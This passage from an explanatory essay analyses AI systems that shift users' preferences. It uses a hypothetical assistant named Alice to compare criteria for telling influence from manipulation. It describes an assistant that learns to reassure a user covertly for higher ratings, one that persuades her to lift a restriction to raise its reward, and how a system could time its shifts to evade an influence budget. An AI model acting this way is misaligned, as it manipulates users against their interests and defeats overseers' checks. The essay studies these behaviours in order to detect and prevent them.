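Kanwal and Tran agree that preference change should be part of the model, but they object to using inaction as the baseline. They argue that ParetoUD would probably recommend inaction in many real situations, and that a system people use every day can't avoid influencing them. They propose limiting and directing the influence instead. This makes alignment a control problem, in which the system steers a changing process while staying within set limits.

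Their approach rests on three axioms:

- Preferences are layered. People have immediate wants, practical goals, longer commitments tied to their identity, and abstract values, and these can conflict.
- Preferences are dynamic. They change with age, circumstances and bodily states such as hunger, and people who plan to wait for a larger reward often change their minds when a smaller one is within reach.
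- Preferences are constructed through interaction. People form them partly by acting, using tools, dealing with others and answering questions about what they want.

The first axiom allows a different reading of Alice, who asked her assistant to refuse her future requests for unhealthy food and later told it to order some. A DR-MDP models her as two versions of a person who disagree. If her preferences are layered, she may have had both a commitment to her health and an appetite for fast food all along, with the appetite stronger that evening.

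The model tracks the state of the world x, the person's layered preferences θ and, separately, their beliefs b. It also separates the AI's action a from the interaction structure m, meaning how the system presents information, frames options and asks for input. Together these determine what happens next:

(x_{t+1}, θ_{t+1}, b_{t+1}) ~ P( · | x_t, θ_t, b_t, a_t, m_t)

The AI learns a, while designers and institutions set m, so the model separates influence that comes from optimisation from influence that comes from other sources, such as an app's layout. The system's target is the person's well-being over the whole course of events. Nobody can observe this directly, so the system maximises an estimate of it, and may use only policies that satisfy five "meta-preferences", or rules about how it may change a person.

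| Meta-preference | What it requires | Formal condition |
|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | The system doesn't set a person's layers of preference against each other | Total disagreement between layers, with later disagreement discounted, stays below a tolerance |
| Reflective endorsement | The person doesn't regret the outcome, judged by their preferences at the end | Dissatisfaction in hindsight stays below a tolerance |
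| Bounded influence | The system shifts preferences only so far from a reference course | A cumulative budget B and a per-step cap δ_max |
| Epistemic integrity | The system doesn't make people more mistaken about facts that shape their preferences | Expected error in those beliefs doesn't rise from one step to the next |
| Empowerment under uncertainty | The less certain the system is of what someone wants, the more it keeps their options open | No formula given |

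Bounded influence is the most fully specified of the conditions on preference change. It compares the person's expected preferences under the system's policy π with those under a reference policy π₀:

Δ(t) = d( E_π[θ_t], E_π₀[θ_t] )

where d is some measure of distance. A policy is admissible only if

Σ_t Δ(t) ≤ B and Δ(t) ≤ δ_max for every t

For a tutoring system, Kanwal and Tran suggest using a human tutor as the baseline instead of inaction. This would allow a good deal of influence that an inaction baseline would count against the budget.

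Suppose a household would rate frozen pizza 3 out of 10 throughout a ten-week period without the dinner assistant, and the assistant raises this to 5. If it does so in the first week and the taste lasts, the gap is 2 in each of the ten weeks, for a total of 20. If it does so in the last week, the total is only 2. With a budget of B = 15 and δ_max = 2.5, the early change is forbidden and the late one is allowed, even though the household ends up liking pizza equally in both cases. The amount of budget used therefore depends on how long a shift lasts within the period as well as how large it is, so a system could use less of it by waiting until near the end to change preferences.

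Kanwal and Tran introduce the cap to limit the speed of change, but Δ(t) is the total gap from the reference course at step t, not the change since the previous step. A gap of 2 satisfies the cap above whether it developed overnight or over ten weeks. Limiting speed would require a condition on the difference between successive gaps.

A more serious weakness is that the formula compares averages. A news assistant might make an undecided reader strongly left-wing or strongly right-wing with equal probability. The average of the two outcomes can match the position of a reader who stayed undecided, in which case the measured influence is zero. Carroll's definition of influence would detect this case, because it compares the probability of every possible course of preferences with its probability under inaction.

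Constructive Alignment mainly adds information that a DR-MDP merges into θ. Because it models beliefs separately, it can treat Bob and Diana differently. If the conspiracy theories are false and affect what Bob wants, showing them to him violates epistemic integrity. Nudging Diana to exercise need not mislead her. Reflective endorsement alone could not distinguish the two cases, because each person ends up approving of what the system did. Reflective endorsement resembles final reward and has the same weakness if nothing else restrains the system.

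Beliefs don't account for every case. The tea drinker who spent a month being served coffee may have learned nothing false. If her layers of preference don't conflict and she is content with the result, only bounded influence protects her original taste, and how well it does depends on B, δ_max and the reference policy. Kanwal and Tran describe each of these, along with the distance measure and the other tolerances, as an open research question that involves both evidence and value judgements. They also concede that a no-intervention reference is inadequate when someone's existing course is harmful, as with addiction.

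The framework appeared at a workshop in January 2026 as a conceptual sketch, with no experiment, simulation or trained system. To test it, a researcher would first have to measure θ and b, which are hidden, and forecast how each would have developed under the reference policy. The recommender simulations suggest that such forecasts are possible but least reliable where a system has changed people most.

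### Other proposals since 2025

*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) treats influence on raters as a way to get better data, rather than as a problem, as is usual. The paper considers influencing raters so that their choices fit the model of preference that RLHF assumes, and it analyses three such models, including the usual one based on total reward. Whether this influence is harmless depends on whether raters are only learning to express a judgement more clearly or are also changing it, which is the earlier distinction between ratings and wants.

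Tomašev and colleagues study a population instead of a single user. Values shift across generations, through cultural drift and after sudden changes in conditions, so a system can become outdated without having influenced anyone. They model how the strength of alignment interacts with a changing environment, the pattern of social connections and differences among people. Carroll and colleagues had suggested a similar extension, in which the changing reward function belongs to a group. In a group, unlike in Bob's case, the people who lose out from a change may not be those who come to endorse it.

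Economists face the same problem when they measure welfare by how far people get what they choose. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) argues that this measure becomes fragile once AI systems help to produce the preferences they satisfy. An assistant could faithfully follow a person's stated goal while gradually reducing their ability to revise it. The paper instead proposes valuing commitments that are informed, endorsed on reflection and still open to revision. This would favor some versions of a person over others because of how they came about and what they can still become. None of the eight objectives takes either factor into account.

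*Moral Change or Noise?* examines whether a system should follow someone's earlier moral preferences, their latest ones or a combination when their judgements shift between sessions. In two groups of participants, later answers were more predictable and depended on fewer features of each case. The participants might have stopped weighing all the information, in which case a system should arguably follow their earlier answers, or they might have worked out what mattered to them, in which case the later answers are the better guide. The recorded choices look the same either way, and the paper concludes that alignment requires understanding why the preferences changed.

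## How to tell acceptable influence from manipulation

Teachers and therapists change what people want, and people seek them out for that reason, so a rule against all influence would be too broad. A Dynamic Reward MDP can't identify the acceptable cases. Conspiracy theories convert Bob, and a trainer nudges Diana to be more active, but both cases have the same rewards and transitions. Carroll and colleagues note that a designer could write a special rule for these two cases, but a social media platform affects people's hobbies, travel plans and party loyalties at once, and a separate rule for each would rarely be practical.

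Telling acceptable influence from manipulation requires information that the model leaves out. That information might be how the person's preferences changed, whether they agreed to the change, how it affected them or what the system was meant to do. Researchers have proposed criteria of each kind, and we can test them on one case.

### Three histories behind one request

Alice, who has health problems, asked her assistant to refuse unhealthy food orders and later told it to order fast food. Suppose she sent the first message on a Monday and the second on a Friday several weeks later. The two messages could have very different histories:

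- **Craving.** Alice is tired and hungry. The assistant has said nothing about her health since Monday.
- **Reassurance.** The assistant has soothed her worries for weeks, because it learned in training that this satisfies users more than encouraging them to eat well. She now eats fast food without guilt and is content, though on that Monday the prospect would have horrified her.
- **Doctor's letter.** Alice's doctor has written to say that her condition has cleared up, and the assistant has helped her understand the letter.

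The reassurance version comes from Carroll and colleagues, and the letter is a variation in which the influence seems harmless. A ban on influence would stop the assistant from explaining the letter. Her messages alone can't show which history is true, but the answer affects how a developer should train on them. *Moral Change or Noise?* suggests reweighting the data when a change in preferences is legitimate, and using noise-tolerant methods when people's answers merely fluctuate.

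Alice's case raises the questions of whether the assistant's earlier behaviour was acceptable and whether it should now place the order. Most of the criteria are more useful for answering one question than the other.

### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, found that definitions of manipulation draw on four elements: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. They don't settle on a single definition, but they reject the cautious view that all intentional influence is manipulative, since a system that chooses the order of maths exercises is useless unless it changes what students believe.

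The reassuring assistant had an incentive to influence Alice, but the assistant that explained the letter may have had one too, because a relieved patient probably gives good ratings. A language model can also learn to manipulate without an incentive, by imitating novels and internet text. Carroll, Chan and colleagues still expect training incentives to cause a significant share of the manipulation that systems learn, so it is useful to look for manipulation where those incentives exist.

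"Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems" says a system has intent if it can be understood as engaged in "a reasoning or planning process for how the behaviour impacts some objective". This excludes accidents, such as a harmful reply that a system tries once at random during training. Henry Ashton, a co-author, had earlier proposed a test based on criminal law. Under that test, a system intends a result if it had alternatives, could observe the result, foresaw that its action would cause it and benefited from it. Foresight is the hardest of these to establish for a language model, because its expectations about the world are implicit.

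An experiment might be a more practical test. The paper cites a definition of agents as systems that would change their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. A developer could train a copy of Alice's assistant on simulated users whose satisfaction doesn't rise when it soothes them. If the copy doesn't soothe them, the original assistant had probably learned to do so for its effect on users. But a good teacher also chooses explanations for their effect on students, so intent alone doesn't make influence manipulative. Financial regulators disagree about whether intent is necessary, since market manipulation must be intentional in the United States but not in the United Kingdom.

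Covertness distinguishes the assistant's reassurance from its explanation of the letter more clearly. Carroll, Chan and colleagues classify influence that a person knows about and agrees to as persuasion, and influence that they know about but don't agree to as coercion. Manipulation probably requires that the person be unaware of the influence. Alice knows that the assistant is explaining the letter to inform her. She reads every reassuring message, but she doesn't know that the assistant learned to write them because they satisfy users.

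Under this scheme, if the assistant refuses Alice's order on Friday, the refusal resembles coercion even though she asked the assistant to refuse, because she knows what it is doing and objects. Under a stricter definition, coercion leaves someone only one acceptable option, so the assistant isn't coercing Alice, who can order the food herself.

Checking that the assistant's statements are true would not be enough, because true statements can mislead. Someone who wants to keep a friend off a plane can mention recent crashes, and the assistant could soothe Alice with true stories about people who ate badly and lived to ninety. Openness is not a complete safeguard either. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), which proposed definitions while the law was still a draft, treats covertness as a good proxy for manipulation but warns that relying on it can backfire. An assistant might announce that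 it aims to keep users cheerful and still reassure them just as effectively.

More recently, *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defined AI manipulation as covertly steering a user's beliefs, emotions or decisions towards an objective hidden from the user. The paper uses shifts in belief to test whether an interface that discloses manipulation can counter its effects. A researcher could ask Alice how serious she thinks her condition is before and after she talks to the assistant. But the doctor's letter might change her answer as much as the reassurance did, so a shift in belief is evidence of influence but not necessarily of manipulation. Comparing her answers with her doctor's assessment would help to distinguish manipulation from acceptable influence.

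One proposal is that an action harms someone if they would have been better off overall without it. Reassurance makes Alice happier but probably less healthy, so whether it harms her depends on how much happiness and health each count. It also depends on the baseline. If any significant departure from her state on Monday counts as harm, the letter harmed her too. It is also unclear whether manipulation must be harmful. Making registration the default on organ donor forms greatly increases registrations, partly because people can't be bothered to opt out. Some would call this beneficial manipulation, while others would say that bypassing people's deliberation is itself a harm.

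### How the change came about

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan et al., 2024) describes several ways preferences change: people adapt to their circumstances, drift, learn, reflect or deliberately cultivate a taste. When the cause is learning or reflection, an assistant can aim for what the person would want if they were better informed. This standard favours the letter over the reassurance if the reassurance left Alice with a false belief. But if she understands the risks and has come to care more about pleasure than about a long life, neither her old preference nor her new one is better informed, so the standard doesn't favour either.

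Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that avoiding undesirable shifts of this kind would require separating legitimate from illegitimate value change, a distinction that the researcher Nora Ammann has tried to draw. Ammann judges the process instead of the new values, because a change in values also changes the standard by which a person would judge them. She considers how far the person directed the change and whether they could slow, stop or redirect it. In her view, someone who suspects there is more to jazz than they can hear and goes to concerts until they love it has changed legitimately, while a cult member whose leaders instilled the same love of jazz through coercive persuasion has not.

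By this standard the reassurance was illegitimate, because it weakened the worry that might have led Alice to reconsider. Explaining the letter was legitimate, as long as she could question it or consult another doctor. The tea drinker who was served coffee for a month falls in between. She could presumably have asked for tea at any time, but she never set out to change. Ammann finds a similar grey area when a recommender turns an indifferent viewer into a jazz enthusiast, and offers self-determination as a starting point for an account of legitimacy.

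Alice's original request is harder to judge because the two conditions conflict. She chose the restriction freely, but if the assistant enforces it strictly, she can't reverse it. If she later asks to lift it, the assistant could partly meet both conditions by asking her to confirm the next morning. She could then still lift the restriction after thinking it over, but would be unlikely to do so because of a craving.

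### Weighing earlier and later selves

Judging the process doesn't settle whether the assistant should place the order. Richard Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* addresses decisions of this kind by weighing a person's past, present and future selves. Suppose that, compared with refusing, placing the order is worth −8 to Alice as she was on Monday, 10 to her on Friday and −6 to her on Saturday, when she will regret it. If her present self has weight w and the other two share the rest equally, the total is

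10w − 7(1 − w) = 17w − 7

The assistant should place the order if w is greater than 7/17, or about 41%. If all three selves have equal weight, it should refuse.

The answer therefore depends on the weights, and the assistant can also influence the scores. If weeks of reassurance lead Alice to value the order at 10 on Saturday too, the equally weighted total rises from about −1.3 to 4, and the order wins. An assistant that maximises this total gains by changing the preferences of the later selves it counts, just as a system maximising real-time reward gained by converting Bob. The doctor's letter could produce the same numbers.

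Like real-time reward, the calculation depends on scores from a person's different selves being comparable, which is disputed. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that treating a person as a collection of moments ignores the practical unity that makes them one person.

The philosopher L. A. Paul doubts that people can evaluate, before a transformative experience, the self it will produce. Alice's Friday meal is hardly transformative, since she has presumably eaten fast food before and can guess how she will feel on Saturday. Becoming a parent is a better example, and coming to rely on an AI for comfort might be another. If Paul is right, nobody could supply the future self's score in such cases, and the person's prior consent would be poorly informed.

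### Asking people how they want to change

Another approach is to ask people about their meta-preferences, meaning how they want their own preferences to change. Kanwal and Tran use the word differently, for limits that a system must respect. Carroll, Chan and colleagues suggest that Meta could ask users how much time they want to spend on Facebook next month and have its recommender take the answer into account. A platform could also ask users, after their preferences have changed, whether they approve of the change.

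Alice's request on Monday is close to a meta-preference, because it tells the assistant how to treat wishes she expects to have later. Asking for her approval only afterwards would not catch the reassurance, because she is now content. Requiring her approval beforehand as well would rule it out. But requiring both might also rule out help with the letter, unless the earlier question allowed for conditions. On Monday, Alice doesn't want to return to fast food, but she might accept it if her doctor said her condition had gone. No questionnaire could cover every such condition.

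An assistant can change meta-preferences too. After weeks of reassurance, Alice may sincerely ask for more of it because she no longer wants to worry. If the assistant always follows her latest meta-preference, it has the same incentive to shape her judgement as a system that maximises final reward. If it always follows her earliest, it holds her to it even if she changes her mind. Carroll, Chan and colleagues also note that platforms have a conflict of interest when users want to spend less time on them, and that respecting some meta-preferences may be unethical. For example, an assistant might reasonably refuse to help someone who wants to care less about their children.

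### Standards for an assistant's role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose replacing preference satisfaction with standards suited to a system's social role. For a general-purpose assistant, the standard is the ideal of a good assistant, one that doesn't assume it knows what someone wants. When a choice is hard, it helps the person make an informed decision without pretending to know which option is best. It recognises that a person's values can take priority over their immediate requests, and it lets those values develop without manipulating them. It also respects other people's interests.

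On Friday, a good assistant would probably remind Alice of her earlier request and the reason for it. If she insists, the ideal supports both refusing and complying, because her values may outweigh her new request but the assistant should also respect her autonomy. A narrower role can settle which to do. A delivery app can take the order, while a diet coach she hired to say no has good reason to refuse.

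The proposal is partly circular, since an assistant can't follow an instruction to avoid manipulation until someone has defined manipulation. But the role does give other people a way to assess the system's conduct without first deciding which Alice is right. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that RLHF already works somewhat like this, because raters usually judge whether an answer is helpful or harmless, not whether it suits them personally. However, a rater who sees one reassuring reply may find it kind, since a pattern of such replies only becomes visible over weeks. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone with a stake in a system to negotiate its standards, which would also limit a company's freedom to define good assistance as whatever keeps users coming back.

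An assistant can gain from changing the instructions it receives. Suppose training scores the assistant by how well it satisfies whatever instruction is in force. While its user, Alice, wants it to refuse unhealthy food orders, it scores 4 points a day, because refusals are awkward. Once she lets it order anything, it scores 9. An assistant that adds up its score across both instructions gains 5 points a day by persuading her to lift the restriction.

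One suggested remedy is to give the assistant incomplete preferences. It would compare two courses of events only if Alice gives the same instructions at the same times in both. It could try to serve her well under each instruction but would have no preference about whether she lifts the restriction. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say it is unclear how to engineer this at scale. The remedy also wouldn't stop an assistant that soothes people because it has learned to imitate soothing text.

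### Agreement, conflict and what a developer could check

The criteria give these answers in Alice's case:

| Criterion | Was the reassurance acceptable? | Should the assistant place the order after a craving? | What a developer could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incentive | Suspect, because it paid off in training | No answer | Whether ratings rise after users change their views |
| Intent | Suspect, if the assistant learned it for its effect | No answer | Whether the behaviour disappears in a simulation where it has no effect |
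| Covertness | No | Refusing may be coercive | What the system discloses, and what users understand of it |
| Harm | Depends on how much health and contentment count | Depends on the same thing | Outcomes such as health or spending, against a chosen baseline |
| Legitimate process | No | Unclear, because she chose a limit she can't reverse | Whether users began the change and can undo it |
| Weighing selves | Depends on the weights | Depends on the weights | Little, until someone sets the weights |
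| Meta-preferences | No beforehand, yes afterwards | No, by her wish on Monday | Users' answers before and after |
| Role standards | No | Depends on the role | Reviewers' judgements of whole conversation histories |

Theories based on covertness, legitimate process, earlier meta-preferences and role standards all count against the reassurance, and they can all allow the assistant to explain the letter. A developer could therefore act on cases like these without deciding which theory is correct. The conflict is sharpest over the craving, where definitions of manipulation offer little help because the assistant has done nothing to change Alice. The choice in that case is between upholding a commitment she made freely and respecting her freedom to abandon it.

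The checks also vary in reliability. A developer can test incentives in simulation, but the result depends on how closely the simulated users resemble real ones. People asked whether a system has influenced them may not know, and the question itself can prompt them to say yes. Even a system's designers may not understand its strategies well enough to explain them.

Most of the useful checks require a record of what the person wanted at the start and what the system said afterwards. Carroll, Chan and colleagues cite a legal scholar's warning that companies that personalise advertising may create too many versions to monitor or recover later. The same could happen with AI assistants. With full histories, a developer could look for users who reversed a standing request and read what the assistant had told them in the meantime. This search would find both the reassurance and the doctor's letter,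 and a reviewer would still have to judge which was manipulation.
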